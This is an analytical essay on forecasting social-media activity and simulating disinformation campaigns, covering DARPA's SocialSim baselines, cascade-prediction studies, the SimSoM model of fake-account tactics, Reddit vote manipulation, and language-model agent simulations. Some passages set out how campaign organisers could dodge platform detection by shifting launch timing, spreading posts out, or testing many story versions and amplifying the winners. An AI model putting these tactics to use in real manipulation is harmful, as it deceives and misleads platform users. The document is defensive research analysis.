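The SocialSim evaluators compared forecasts with a replay baseline, while journal reviewers repeatedly asked the South Florida team for comparisons with ARIMA, a standard statistical method. In a study published in its final form in March 2023, Ng and colleagues tested which baseline was harder to beat. They used five topics from each of three subjects (Venezuela, China's projects in Pakistan and China's projects in East Africa) on both Twitter and YouTube, which gave 30 series. Each method predicted hourly post counts for one week.

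The replay baseline copies the previous 168 hours. ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, predicts each hour from a weighted sum of recent hours and recent forecasting errors, often after converting the series from levels to changes. A Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, instead treats posts as events that make further posts more likely for a while:

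rate at time *t* = μ + Σ αβ × e^(−β × (*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here μ is the background rate, the sum runs over earlier posts at times *t*ᵢ, α is the average number of further posts that each post triggers directly, and β sets how quickly its influence fades. With μ at 2 posts an hour, α at 0.5 and β at 1, a new post raises the rate by 0.5 posts an hour at first, and this effect falls to 0.18 after an hour. The long-run average is 2 / (1 − 0.5), or 4 posts an hour. If α reaches 1, activity can keep growing, as in the independent cascade model when each sharer brings in more than one other user. Ng and colleagues also tried averaging the ARIMA and Hawkes forecasts.

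Their results give six scores for each of six datasets, one per subject and platform. This is how often each method had the lowest error:

| Measure | Replay | ARIMA | Hawkes | Average of ARIMA and Hawkes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly total | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Root mean squared error | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Hourly percentage error | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Dynamic time warping | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Skewness | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
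| Volatility | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Replay never had the lowest root mean squared error, which heavily penalises a spike predicted in the wrong hour. ARIMA beat both replay and Hawkes on this measure for 23 of the 30 topics, but Ng and colleagues found that many of its forecasts looked nothing like real activity. Some repeated the same smooth wave every day, and one was almost a straight line. ARIMA also had an advantage because Ng and colleagues had chosen its settings to minimise root mean squared error in the week before the test.

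The combined score divides each method's error by the sum of all four methods' errors, then averages the results over the six measures. An average method would score 0.25, and lower is better. Replay came first with 0.219, followed by the averaged forecast with 0.233, Hawkes with 0.237 and ARIMA with 0.311. Replay's lead over the next two is small, and each subject had only one test week, so a different week might have changed the order. Weighting all six measures equally also affects the result. Still, Replay did strikingly well for a method with no parameters and no training time, when ARIMA needed about 12 hours of computing per topic.

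Replay was weakest on Venezuelan Twitter, where it had the worst combined score. The test week included the violent standoffs over humanitarian aid, and the previous week's data could not include reactions to them. For Twitter discussion of the Pakistan project, replay's total was off by only 0.64 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for Hawkes and 271 per cent for ARIMA. That total combines five topics, so errors on separate topics may have cancelled out.

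Ng and colleagues also compared replay with ARIMA over shorter periods. When both methods received each day's real data before predicting the next day, replay did better in 66 of 90 comparisons on Twitter and 68 of 90 on YouTube. Over a full week without updates, it did better in slightly more than half of the comparisons on Twitter and 59 per cent on YouTube. Ng and colleagues end by suggesting ARIMA for next-day forecasts, although their own results favour replay there.

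The real series were not entirely reliable either. Ng and colleagues had millions of posts, too many to label by hand, so they used language models trained on about 10,000 labelled texts per subject. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the labelling scored 0.66 for Venezuela, 0.73 for Pakistan and 0.83 for East Africa. Some series were also tiny. The YouTube discussion of China's treatment of the Uighurs had 52 posts in 66 days, so almost every hour had none. Modellers can learn little about bursts from such a series, but it counted as one topic among 30, just like the 3.5 million tweets about Venezuela's military.

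### Lessons from four years of SocialSim

Iamnitchi and colleagues worked on SocialSim for more than four years, and DARPA tested their forecasts on unseen data twice a year. Their simulator worked from the top down, so it was not strictly an agent-based model. Machine-learning models predicted how many posts and users each topic would have, a second program arranged the posts into conversation trees, and a third assigned users to them. The team had started with models that predicted each user's actions directly, but the three-part design scored much better.

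This design makes it easy to see the limits of prediction. In tests on discussion of China's projects in East Africa, on Twitter and elsewhere, two families of models predicted the volume of activity with 35.6 to 46 per cent less error than replay. They predicted the network of who responded to whom with only 14.6 to 29.6 per cent less error. These gains are relative, so a model can improve greatly on replay and still have a large error. If replay is off by 50 per cent and a model by 30 per cent, the model's gain is 40 per cent.

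Individual users were hard to predict because most had left little data. More than 75 per cent of users in the Venezuela and Pakistan data had an average weekly activity of zero, and a model trained on such histories tends to predict far too little activity. At least 75 per cent of the pairs of users who interacted did so only once in about two months, so past partners were a poor guide to future ones. The team got better results by grouping users by type, placing those whose retweets often attracted further retweets at the branching points of the trees and those whose retweets usually went no further at the ends.

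In the East Africa data, at least 60 per cent of the users active on Twitter each day of the test period, and at least 90 per cent of those on YouTube, had not appeared in the training data. The team could predict how many newcomers would arrive and treat them as ordinary retweeters, but it could not know who they were. This is a serious limitation for studying campaigns, because newly created fake accounts are also newcomers, and treating every newcomer as an ordinary retweeter means assuming that none of them is fake.

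Errors in the totals also carry over into predictions that depend on them. Iamnitchi and colleagues compared the simulated and real distributions of responses across users for eight East Africa topics. The simulator was more accurate than replay on six topics when given the true volume of activity, but less accurate on six when it had to use its own predicted volume, based only on past activity on the platform. On discussion of debt, for example, its error was 0.72 with the true volume and 2.56 with the predicted one, compared with 1.29 for replay. A published test that supplies the true volume could therefore make a simulator look much more accurate than it would be in practice.

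The percentage errors for volume, averaged over topics, also include a win for replay:

| Model | Venezuela, Twitter | Venezuela, YouTube | Pakistan, Twitter | Pakistan, YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform activity only | 107 | 63 | 102 | 53 |
| With outside events | 111 | 93 | 76 | 51 |
| Average of models with outside events | 90 | 59 | 146 | 50 |
| Replay | 399 | 52 | 825 | 67 |
| Zero posts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

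The last row follows from the definition of percentage error. On Venezuelan Twitter, two of the three trained models did worse than a forecast that nobody would post anything, and the third only slightly better. Huge overestimates on a few small topics may be responsible, and the models may still have been useful for the large topics. Even so, the figures fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that total activity on a topic can be predicted "with high accuracy" one or two weeks ahead. They also show how much the averaging matters, because replay was off by 825 per cent on the Pakistan tweets here but by 0.64 per cent in Ng and colleagues' combined total, though the two tests may differ in other ways.

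Outside events made little consistent difference to the totals, but they mattered for timing. Models trained only on platform activity tended to predict flat lines or a drift back towards the average, so the team added data on outside events from GDELT, a database of news reports, and ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest. No single source worked everywhere; Reddit activity helped with several Venezuelan topics on Twitter, while the news and conflict databases helped with Pakistan.

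Even these signals helped only with short-term forecasts. With three days of recent events, the models could usually predict the next day's rises and falls. When they used 21 days of events to predict the following 21 days, the forecasts were almost flat. SocialSim's challenges ran for weeks, so a model without fresh information had to forecast well past its latest data for most of the test.

Longer histories did not help much either. When the team assigned users to YouTube comments, the gain over replay was largest with six days of history, at 19.5 per cent, and fell to 17.5 per cent with 40 days. The difference is small, but it agrees with the GitHub finding that a month of data was better than several.

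### Predicting a single cascade

A forecast for a whole topic can be accurate because errors on thousands of cascades cancel out, but that doesn't help when forecasting the spread of a particular false story. The South Florida team's model of Reddit discussions matched the overall distribution of conversation sizes better than its baselines, but did poorly on very small conversations and on the very large ones that influence campaigns usually try to produce.

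Some of the difficulty may be due to luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website where visitors could listen to songs by unknown bands and download them. Some visitors did not see other people's choices. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", each showing its own download counts. The same song could be a hit in one world and do poorly in another, although the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

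A platform's event log records only one of the ways events could have gone. Even a perfect simulation of the music website would therefore often predict the wrong hit in a single run. It is fairer to run the simulation many times and count how often its results resemble what happened. If a model gives each of a hundred stories a 10 per cent chance of passing 10,000 shares, about ten should pass that mark. This test needs many stories, though, and large cascades are rare.

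Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, were more optimistic. They studied photos that people posted publicly on Facebook in June 2013 and followed the reshares for 28 days. Once a cascade had *k* reshares, they asked whether it would reach the median final size of all cascades that had got that far, rather than how large it would become. Half of those cascades do, by definition, so guessing is right 50 per cent of the time.

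This is almost the same as asking whether the cascade will double in size. Cascade sizes roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that a cascade of size *k* eventually reaches size *x* is (*k*/*x*)^(α − 1). The exponent α was close to 2, so the chance of reaching 2*k* is about a half.

Their model was right about 80 per cent of the time, and it did better on larger cascades. Fast early sharing and breadth, meaning many reshares close to the original post, both suggested that a cascade would keep growing. The content and the original author mattered less as a cascade grew. Cheng and colleagues also found that separate cascades of the same photo reached very different sizes, as the songs had, but that early growth helped predict which would become the largest.

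Doubling is a modest target, however. A cascade has to double ten times to get from 5 reshares to 5,120. If a forecaster had an independent 80 per cent chance of being right at each stage, the chance of getting all ten right would be about 11 per cent. Cheng and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem because it receives new data as the cascade grows. A SocialSim model received no data after the start of the test, so its forecast could not be updated. Cheng and colleagues also left out photos with fewer than five reshares, so their study does not show that anyone can pick the successes from among all new posts.

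Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) examined that harder problem in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. They distinguish predicting a cascade before it starts from "peeking", which means watching its start and predicting the rest. In their words, a forecaster who peeks claims that "X will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today". Such a forecast may help a marketer who can still change an advertising budget, but it does not explain how to make a successful post.

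Their measure was *R*², which compares a model's squared errors with those from always guessing the average:

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the model / squared error of guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0. The study's best models scored below 0.5 when predicting the size of retweet cascades on Twitter, using information about the user, the content and past performance. That information included how identical content had performed before, which a forecaster would not have for a campaign's new story.

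An earlier Twitter study by Bakshy and colleagues, which Martin and colleagues discuss, had an *R*² of about 0.34 for individual cascades, but about 0.98 when the researchers compared average predictions with average outcomes. If the model predicted ten retweets for each tweet in a group, the group averaged about ten, but a particular tweet might get none or fifty. Such a model could help a platform estimate its total traffic but predict the spread of a single rumour poorly.

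Martin and colleagues then simulated cascades on an artificial network to see how much better a forecaster could do with perfect knowledge. Predictions became much more accurate under some conditions, but even a small error in estimating each item's appeal reduced the accuracy considerably, as did modest differences in appeal between items. The earlier example of independent exposures was similarly sensitive to a small change in the chance of sharing.

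These studies date from 2014 and 2016, and newer models with better data may well exceed an *R*² of 0.5. A better model can remove errors that come from missing information, but not those that come from luck. Martin and colleagues' Twitter results can't show how much of the remaining error comes from each, because their simulation used an artificial network and assumed perfect knowledge, which no real forecaster has. The music experiment is better evidence that some luck is unavoidable, since the songs and the type of visitor were the same in every world.

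### A launch and the response to it

The distinction between predicting beforehand and peeking matters for influence campaigns because forecasting how users will respond to a campaign is different from forecasting the campaign itself. An analyst might set up a simulation in which 500 fake accounts start promoting a story at nine on Monday morning, and use it to estimate how many real users will share the story by Friday. This is hard, but past behaviour offers some evidence about how users react. Whether anyone will start such a campaign on Monday depends on a decision that the organisers make outside the platform.

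Outside events helped the South Florida models because news and conflict databases can record a power cut or a protest within hours. Organisers of influence campaigns, however, try to keep a launch secret, and most of the response may be over by the time the campaign appears in the news. A model could still estimate how often campaigns have started in the past, but the record contains mainly campaigns that someone discovered, and organisers can change their plans. They can start a month earlier if they learn that a platform expects operations in the week before an election, or spread their posts over several days if they learn that it looks for sudden bursts.

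Organisers can also use early growth by posting twenty versions of a story, seeing which ones real users pick up, and using their fake accounts to promote those. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this should work better than choosing a version in advance. If so, a simulation that fixes the version at launch would underestimate the campaign's spread, because it would leave out this selection.

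To test whether a simulation can forecast how organic users respond to a campaign, researchers could give the model the times and texts of a known campaign's posts and withhold everything organic users did afterwards. They would also need to remove the organic response from any data on the following weeks, or the answer could leak into the model's inputs. A replay baseline that contains no campaign would be a natural comparison. If the simulation predicted organic shares much better than the baseline did, over several campaigns of different kinds, analysts would have a reason to trust it for the next campaign launch they learn about.

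Even this test would not measure the campaign's effect. The real log contains the shares that followed the launch, but some people might have shared the same story without any fake accounts. An analyst can estimate how many by running the simulation without the campaign, but has no real log to check the estimate against. A good forecast of the response is therefore not enough to support a claim that the campaign caused it.

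### Data for new tests

An outside team could not easily repeat the SocialSim tests. The evaluators published their scoring code, but a licence restricts who can have the data that Iamnitchi and colleagues used, which the contractor Leidos collected. The Facebook study relied on inside access, as two of its authors worked for the company. They used records of what people had seen and clicked to work out whose reshare had led to whose.

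In 2026, GitHub's public event log makes it one of the easier places to test a simulation, although a tester can't check what users saw there. Sittar and colleagues' Reddit dataset is less suitable for testing forecasts of large cascades because of its ten-comment limit.

The EU's data access rules are the most promising route to exposure records, despite the platforms' delays and refusals. To test campaign forecasts, researchers should request records of what users saw and shared in the weeks before and after a known campaign launched, including posts that the platform later removed. Removed posts are easy to overlook. Cheng and colleagues' Facebook data, for instance, excluded every photo that someone deleted within the 28 days.

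## Adding manipulators to the simulation

Researchers can use a simulation to see what users would have done without a campaign, which a real event log doesn't record. They run a model of organic users, run it again with added accounts that they control, and compare the results. This also avoids the ethical problem of spreading harmful falsehoods to real people in order to measure the damage. Mønsted and colleagues used bots on real Twitter users, but the bots spread mostly friendly messages.

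### With and without the campaign

Each version has to run many times because the random draws differ from run to run. Suppose a story gets 200 shares on average without fake accounts and 260 with them, with a standard deviation of 300 between runs. With ten runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is 134 shares, so a gap of 60 could easily be luck. With 400 runs of each, the standard error falls to 21, and a gap of 60 is unlikely to be luck.

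Averages can hide the most important effect of a campaign, which might change nothing in most runs but raise the chance of a very large cascade from 1 to 3 per cent. Researchers should therefore compare the full distribution of outcomes. It also helps to run a version with the same number of extra ordinary accounts in place of the manipulators, because some of the apparent effect of manipulation may come from having more users.

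More runs reduce only the error from random draws. If the rule for sharing is wrong, a million runs will give a very precise estimate of the wrong number. A tiny p-value in such a study therefore shows that two settings differ in the model, but not whether they would differ on Twitter.

### How SimSoM works

In *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran what-if experiments with a model called SimSoM. Its organic users come from a sample of public tweets from June 2017. They kept accounts that did not look automated and had shared at least ten links to news sources, at least one of them low-quality. They then cut the network down to a tightly connected core of 10,006 accounts and removed some of the connections at random. Each account follows about 180 others on average, and who follows whom does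 not change during a run.

When an agent acts, it writes a new message or reshares one from its feed, with equal probability, and the message goes into its followers' feeds. A feed holds only the 15 most recent messages. According to the supplement to Truong and colleagues' preprint of December 2023, this limit is based on about ten million scrolling sessions on Tumblr's mobile app in 2016.

The chance that an agent who reshares will pick message *m* is:

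P(*m*) = *a*ₘ*e*ₘ*r*ₘ / Σ *a*ⱼ*e*ⱼ*r*ⱼ

The sum runs over all messages in the feed. The message's appeal, *a*, is between 0 and 1, and *e* is the number of times that accounts the agent follows have shared it. Recency, *r*, is exp(−0.4*t*^0.4) for a message that has been in the feed for time *t*, so it falls from 1 to 0.67 after one step and 0.37 after ten.

Suppose a feed contains three messages of the same age. One organic message has an appeal of 0.2 and two shares, which gives it a weight of 0.4. Another organic message and a campaign message each have an appeal of 0.1 and one share, which gives each a weight of 0.1. The agent has a 67 per cent chance of picking the first message and a 17 per cent chance of picking each of the others.

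Every message also has a quality score between 0 and 1, which stands for things like accuracy and originality. Organic messages average about 0.9, based on ratings of the news sources in 110,224 tweets about COVID-19, while every campaign message scores 0. Quality doesn't affect sharing in SimSoM. Truong and colleagues use it to measure the outcome by comparing the average quality of the messages in organic users' feeds with the average when there are no fake accounts.

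They had no data on appeal. They chose a distribution with an average of about 0.17 because it made a few messages go viral and left most with little attention, as on Twitter.

### The effect of each tactic

Truong and colleagues added about 500 fake accounts, 5 per cent of the number of organic ones, and varied three parameters:

- **Infiltration** is the probability that each organic user follows each fake account. It ranged from 0.01 to 10 per cent.
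- **Deception** is the probability that a campaign message has the maximum appeal of 1. Otherwise, its appeal comes from the same distribution as that of organic messages.
- **Flooding** multiplies the number of times a campaign message appears to have been shared, by up to 64. It is a form of manipulated amplification.

In the three-message feed, maximum appeal would raise the campaign message's chance of being picked from 17 to 67 per cent. Flooding at 64 would raise it to 93 per cent.

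These were the results for the whole network, averaged over ten runs per setting:

| Tactics | Infiltration | Deception | Flooding | Quality compared with no fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 10% | 0 | 1 | Less than 50% |
| Flooding | 1% | 0 | 64 | Less than 70% |
| Deception | 1% | 1 | 1 | About 70% |
| Infiltration and flooding | 10% | 0 | 64 | 40% |
| Infiltration and deception | 10% | 1 | 1 | 40% |
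| Flooding and deception | 1% | 1 | 64 | Less than 70% |
| All three | 10% | 1 | 64 | 30% |

The last column also indicates how much of people's feeds the campaign messages fill. Since quality does not affect sharing, the organic messages in the feeds should still have an average quality of about 0.9, however many campaign messages surround them. A fall to 70 per cent therefore means that campaign messages fill about 30 per cent of the feeds. With all three tactics, they fill about 70 per cent.

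SimSoM also records exposures, which real event logs lack. A message typically had about ten times as many exposures as reshares. As reshares grew tenfold, exposures grew about 6.3 times for campaign messages but only 3.6 times for organic ones. Truong and colleagues assumed that an agent sees everything in its feed whenever it acts, and they had no real exposure data to check these numbers against.

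### Choices behind the results

Truong and colleagues conclude that infiltration is the most damaging tactic, but this ranking depends partly on how strongly they applied each one. At 10 per cent infiltration, each fake account has about 1,000 organic followers, more than five times as many as the average organic account, and a typical user follows 50 fake accounts alongside 180 real ones. Truong and colleagues tested deception and flooding at 1 per cent infiltration, where a typical user follows only five fake accounts, less than 3 per cent of all the accounts they follow. With maximum deception, those few accounts still filled about 30 per cent of feeds.

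Whether infiltration is the greater threat therefore depends on how hard it is to gain 1,000 followers per account compared with making every message irresistible. SimSoM doesn't model how difficult either is, so its results can't be used to determine which threat is greater.

Truong and colleagues rewired the network and found that fake accounts did more damage when it contained hubs, which are accounts with very many followers. In separate tests, they made hubs, people who share a lot of misinformation, liberals or conservatives more likely than other users to follow fake accounts. Targeting any of these groups did less damage to average quality than choosing followers at random.

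Much of this may come from a single assumption. By default, everyone is equally likely to follow a fake account, regardless of how many real accounts they follow. Consider two users who each follow 50 fake accounts, before anyone reshares anything:

| | Real accounts followed | Fake accounts followed | Fake share of each feed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal users | 180 and 180 | 50 and 50 | 22% and 22% | 22% |
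| Unequal users | 20 and 340 | 50 and 50 | 71% and 13% | 42% |
| Unequal users, hubs targeted | 20 and 340 | 6 and 94 | 22% and 22% | 22% |

In this network, accounts with many followers also tend to follow many others, so a network with hubs also has inequality in how many accounts people follow. In the example, this inequality nearly doubles the average fake share. Targeting hubs brings the share back down, because the fake accounts then compete with more organic messages. Truong and colleagues similarly explain their results by competition in the hubs' feeds. But if people who follow only 20 accounts are choosier about whom they follow, random targeting would do less damage than SimSoM predicts.

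The average also makes a campaign look less successful if it affects only one group. When the fake accounts targeted one political side, that side's feeds got worse while the rest of the network was largely unaffected. An organiser who wanted to reach only conservatives would consider that a success.

*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) reported a different result about hubs, using an earlier version of the model. Its network was artificial, and organic users preferred high-quality messages. Targeting hubs did slightly more damage than random targeting when infiltration was low, especially if users mostly reshared messages instead of writing their own, but it did less damage than random targeting once infiltration passed about 1 per cent.

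Lou and colleagues also found that quality collapsed abruptly at around 1 per cent infiltration, but this threshold reflects their small artificial network more than Twitter. Each user in their main simulations followed only three real accounts, and 1 per cent infiltration meant following about ten of the 1,000 bots. Bots therefore made up about 77 per cent of the accounts that a typical user followed.

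The ranking of infiltration above deception has held up better. It also appears in *Information Pollution by Social Bots* (2019), the first version of the study, which used a different network and a different link between quality and appeal. But these are all versions of one model in which fake accounts can reach organic users only by gaining followers.

Truong and colleagues report that their results are robust to changes in feed size and in how often agents write new messages. However, the runs behind this claim, described in the preprint's supplement, contain no fake accounts. Organic quality stays about the same with feeds of 1 to 128 messages, which is unsurprising when quality has no effect on sharing. Without fake accounts, the runs cannot show whether infiltration would remain the most damaging tactic with a longer feed.

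The preprint also gives the same rounded results for flooding at 32 as the published article gives for 64. This may mean the effect of flooding levels off, but the two versions define flooding slightly differently.

SimSoM treats sharing as simple contagion, an assumption that probably matters most for targeting. *Echo chambers and viral misinformation* models complex contagion instead. At one threshold, a story had about a 65 per cent chance of reaching most people if it started in a random network, and above 85 per cent if it started in a suitably isolated cluster. Concentrating fake accounts could therefore help a campaign if users need reinforcement before they share, as in the earlier example of thirty accounts.

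Truong and colleagues' main comparison with reality concerns how false and low-quality content spreads. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* found that articles from low-credibility sources and from fact-checkers had almost the same distribution of popularity on Twitter. Other research has found that false news spreads further than true news. Lou and colleagues could reproduce either pattern by adjusting infiltration and deception in their model, so matching either pattern is a weak test of it.

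They also describe retracting an earlier paper, which argued that information overload and limited attention could explain why true and false news were equally popular on Facebook. They retracted it after finding an error, because the model could not produce that pattern without bots. Adding bots is one way to fix the model, but not the only one. In SimSoM, for example, quality has no effect on sharing even without bots, which would also make good and bad messages about equally popular.

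### Votes that change the feed

On Reddit, votes let fake accounts reach strangers without gaining followers. Mehta, State and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Estimating the Impact of Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Content Recommendations*. They collected 2.7 million posts and 23 million comments from r/politics, a forum about US politics, and the posting histories of 5,000 of its most active users. They analyzed 2,500 of those users.

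The agents browse a feed and then vote, comment, post or do nothing. To keep the simulation manageable, Mehta and colleagues grouped nearly 32,000 subreddits into 26 categories, but their automatic method picked the right category only 48.5 per cent of the time. They say that agents' habits come from users' histories, yet their pseudocode draws the agents' interests in the categories at random from a uniform distribution, so it is unclear how closely the agents resemble the real users.

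Mehta and colleagues compared runs with and without coordinated accounts under five of Reddit's sorting methods, using a similar amount of coordination each time. They measured how diverse the recommended content was and what share of views and engagement went to misleading posts. Disinformation got far more views over time under "Controversial", which favours posts with many upvotes and many downvotes, and almost none under "Rising", which favours recent posts with many comments and upvotes.

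The result for "Controversial" makes some sense, because downvoting a popular post can make it look more controversial. Mehta and colleagues label these preliminary results as brigading, in which members of one community downvote another's content to bury it, but elsewhere they describe the coordinated accounts as promoting misleading posts. Readers can't tell which behaviour produced the extra views. The paper also doesn't compare the results with a real campaign.

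Their study still reveals an important gap in SimSoM. If about half the tweets that X considers for a user's feed come from accounts the user does not follow, fake engagement may reach people whom the fake accounts never infiltrated. Flooding could then matter more than it does in SimSoM. *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*, by Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian, uses another agent-based model to study this indirect route, in which bots affect users through the recommendation system. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such recommendations could change the effects of the tactics they simulated.

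### Shifting the apparent majority

Other models simulate how fake accounts might affect the opinions people express or hold. In *Are social bots a real threat?*, Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019) used the "spiral of silence", a theory that people keep quiet when they think most others disagree with them.

For example, Ana supports a new law and speaks up if at least half of the people she sees discussing it agree with her. Five of her contacts support it and five oppose it. If a bot joins the opponents, only five out of eleven agree with her, so she goes quiet. Ben also supports the law and follows the same rule. He used to see five supporters, including Ana, and five opponents. Without Ana, he sees four supporters and five opponents, so he goes quiet too. The law now looks less popular, although nobody has changed their mind.

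In Ross and colleagues' simulations, bots that made up only 2 to 4 per cent of a highly polarised network could tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases, depending on their position. The most central actor determined the final consensus 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Central positions therefore help a campaign in this model, whereas targeting hubs reduces the damage in SimSoM. The two results are compatible because the first is about which opinion wins and the second is about the average feed.

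Real bots may not occupy such good positions. *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) examined the spread of content during two such events and found that verified accounts were more central than bots. This doesn't rule out the mechanism, and Ross and colleagues claim only to have shown a way in which bots could shape norms. But it makes their most favourable cases for bots look less typical.

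Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, found that a bot with less direct influence can spread its views further. They extended a model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in which each person has a set of cultural traits. One person sends another a randomly chosen trait, and the receiver adopts it with a probability equal to the share of traits they already have in common. Keijzer and Mäs placed people in a ring, connected them to their nearest neighbours and added a bot that sends traits but never changes its own.

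Suppose Ana and Ben have the same five traits. A weak bot changes one of Ana's. She still shares four with Ben, so if she sends him the new trait, he will adopt it with a probability of 0.8. A strong bot quickly changes all five. Ana then has nothing in common with Ben, so he ignores everything she sends, and the bot cannot influence him through her.

This depends on people ignoring those who differ from them. Keijzer and Mäs report that sensitivity analyses support the result, especially when they adapt the model to online networks. In SimSoM, by contrast, similarity has no effect on whose posts an agent reshares, so the same problem can't arise.

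The models differ in almost every respect that matters for interpreting them:

| | Rule for organic users | Data | Manipulation | Outcome | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Reshare by appeal, popularity and recency | Twitter network from 2017 | Fake accounts gain followers, post appealing messages or flood feeds | Average quality in feeds | Similar patterns of popularity on Twitter |
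| Mehta and colleagues | Browse, vote, comment and post | Reddit users' histories | Coordinated activity affects ranking | Views of misleading posts | No comparison with a real campaign |
| Ross and colleagues | Speak or stay silent, depending on the apparent majority | Findings about individual behaviour | Bots express one opinion | Which opinion dominates | A possible mechanism |
| Keijzer and Mäs | Adopt traits from similar people | Artificial network | A bot never changes its traits | How far the bot's trait spreads | Sensitivity analyses |

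### From feeds to harm

Even if SimSoM predicted feeds perfectly, it would not show how many people a campaign persuaded. Someone may scroll past a false story, disbelieve it or already agree with it. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they examine how fake accounts suppress quality, not how those accounts create agreement with a particular opinion.

SimSoM's users are also unusual. They all shared news often, linked to a low-quality source at least once, and belonged to a tightly connected core. Truong and colleagues chose them to study a vulnerable community. The results may not apply to people who seldom look at political news. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that commentators often overestimate how much problematic content the average person sees.

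The measured harm also depends heavily on the quality scores given to campaign messages. If these messages fill half of the feeds and have a quality of 0, average quality falls to 50 per cent of its normal level. If they have a quality of 0.45, half the organic average, it falls only to 75 per cent. The harm is twice as large in the first case, even though the agents behave identically in both. Some campaigns are hard to score because they mix accurate stories with false ones or promote true stories selectively.

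Organic users may also adapt by unfollowing accounts that post too much, and platforms can remove accounts. Truong and colleagues justify their fixed network with evidence that people are slow to unfollow. A fixed network is reasonable for a short simulation but less so for a campaign that lasts months. Adaptation could also increase the harm. If people learn that their feeds contain many fakes, they may stop trusting genuine posts, and SimSoM would record no loss because the quality of those posts would not change.

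### Whether the rankings hold

A defender of these models could reply that a platform needs to know which weakness to fix first, not the exact size of the harm, and that a model can rank the weaknesses correctly even if all its numbers are wrong.

This reply works for the quality scores. Giving campaign messages a quality of 0.45 instead of 0 halves the loss from every tactic, so the tactics' ranking stays the same. Any other fixed score below the organic average also preserves the ranking.

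It fails when an error affects some tactics more than others. Leaving out recommendations from strangers probably understates flooding more than infiltration. Assuming simple contagion may understate the effect of concentrating fake accounts on one group. The ranking of random targeting above hub targeting is especially doubtful because it reversed at low infiltration in the 2019 version. If real bots tend to be on the edges of the network, low infiltration may be the more realistic case.

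Ranking tactics by damage also does not establish which countermeasure is best. Truong and colleagues recommend making infiltration harder, asking accounts that post at very high rates to prove they are human, and warning users about suspicious accounts, but they did not simulate any of these measures. The best measure depends on how much each one would reduce a tactic and how many genuine users it would inconvenience. A measure that halves flooding could be better than one that reduces infiltration by 2 per cent, even if infiltration is the more damaging tactic.

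*BotSim* (Ng and Carley, 2026) simulates a countermeasure by adding helpful bots to a society where conspiracy theories spread. One type of bot turns bad information into good. Researchers can use the simulation to explore where such bots would help, but how well they would work in practice depends on whether people accept their corrections, which requires evidence from outside the model.

The easiest way to test a ranking is to rerun the experiment with simple and complex contagion, with feeds from followed accounts and from recommendations, and with users who do or don't unfollow. Researchers could then report how often infiltration remains the most damaging tactic. If it comes first under nearly all plausible combinations of these assumptions, a platform has a reason to focus on it even without knowing which combination is right.

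Data from past campaigns would provide a harder test. Researchers could use exposure records to check whether fake accounts with more organic followers reached more people than those that posted more often. The result would not be conclusive, because an account might have gained its followers by posting good jokes that would have spread without them.

A platform could do better with an experiment on its own defences. It could make it harder for new accounts to gain followers in some randomly chosen communities, limit very frequent posting in others, and leave the rest alone. It would need to randomise whole communities, since users in one group could otherwise pass messages to users in another. Before the experiment, the researchers would publish the simulation's predicted ranking of the two measures. Afterwards, they would compare how much content from accounts later identified as fake had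 appeared in organic users' feeds in each group. Nobody would have to launch a campaign, but the test would work only if enough fake accounts were already active.

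## Language-model agents as users and campaigners

SimSoM represents a campaign message with little more than a few numbers, such as its appeal and its age. Because the message has no words, the model can't be used to test whether a joke would spread further than a threat, or what would happen if the organisers changed their story halfway through. Some researchers now use a large language model to generate simulated users' actions and posts. The agents' behaviour is much richer as a result, but it is harder to tell how closely it resembles what people do.

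### A model in place of the rule

When a language-model agent's turn comes, the program assembles a prompt, the text the model responds to. The prompt might begin with a persona, such as a 34-year-old nurse who distrusts politicians, followed by a memory of the agent's recent posts and the replies to them, a feed of a dozen posts by others, and a list of permitted actions. The model might answer that the nurse reposts the third item with the comment "My cousin was there". The program records the repost in the event log and puts the comment in other agents' feeds, so it becomes part of their prompts.

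*A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues, 2024) presents an early system of this kind for studying manipulation. It connects Concordia, a framework that simulates agents' offline lives, to a server running Mastodon, an open-source social network similar to Twitter, and uses repeated surveys to track the agents' political positions. In an example from the conference abstract, *Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, partisan manipulation of the agents affects an election. The team tailored the example to demonstrate the software, so it is not evidence of how easily anyone could swing a real election.

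Because these agents read and write text, a campaign can influence them without gaining many shares. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) simulated 100 channels on Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's posts. They added fake channels that spread an invented story and let some of the simulated channels read them. In two one-week runs, the simulated channels forwarded the fake channels' posts only two to five times, but they published 46 and 31 posts of their own that restated the story. Counting only forwards would therefore have missed most of the story's spread. When none of the simulated channels could read the fake ones, none restated the story.

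The agents can also give reasons for their actions, which may help a researcher find a bug or think of a hypothesis. But the model generates these reasons in the same way as any other text, and they may have little to do with what caused the action.

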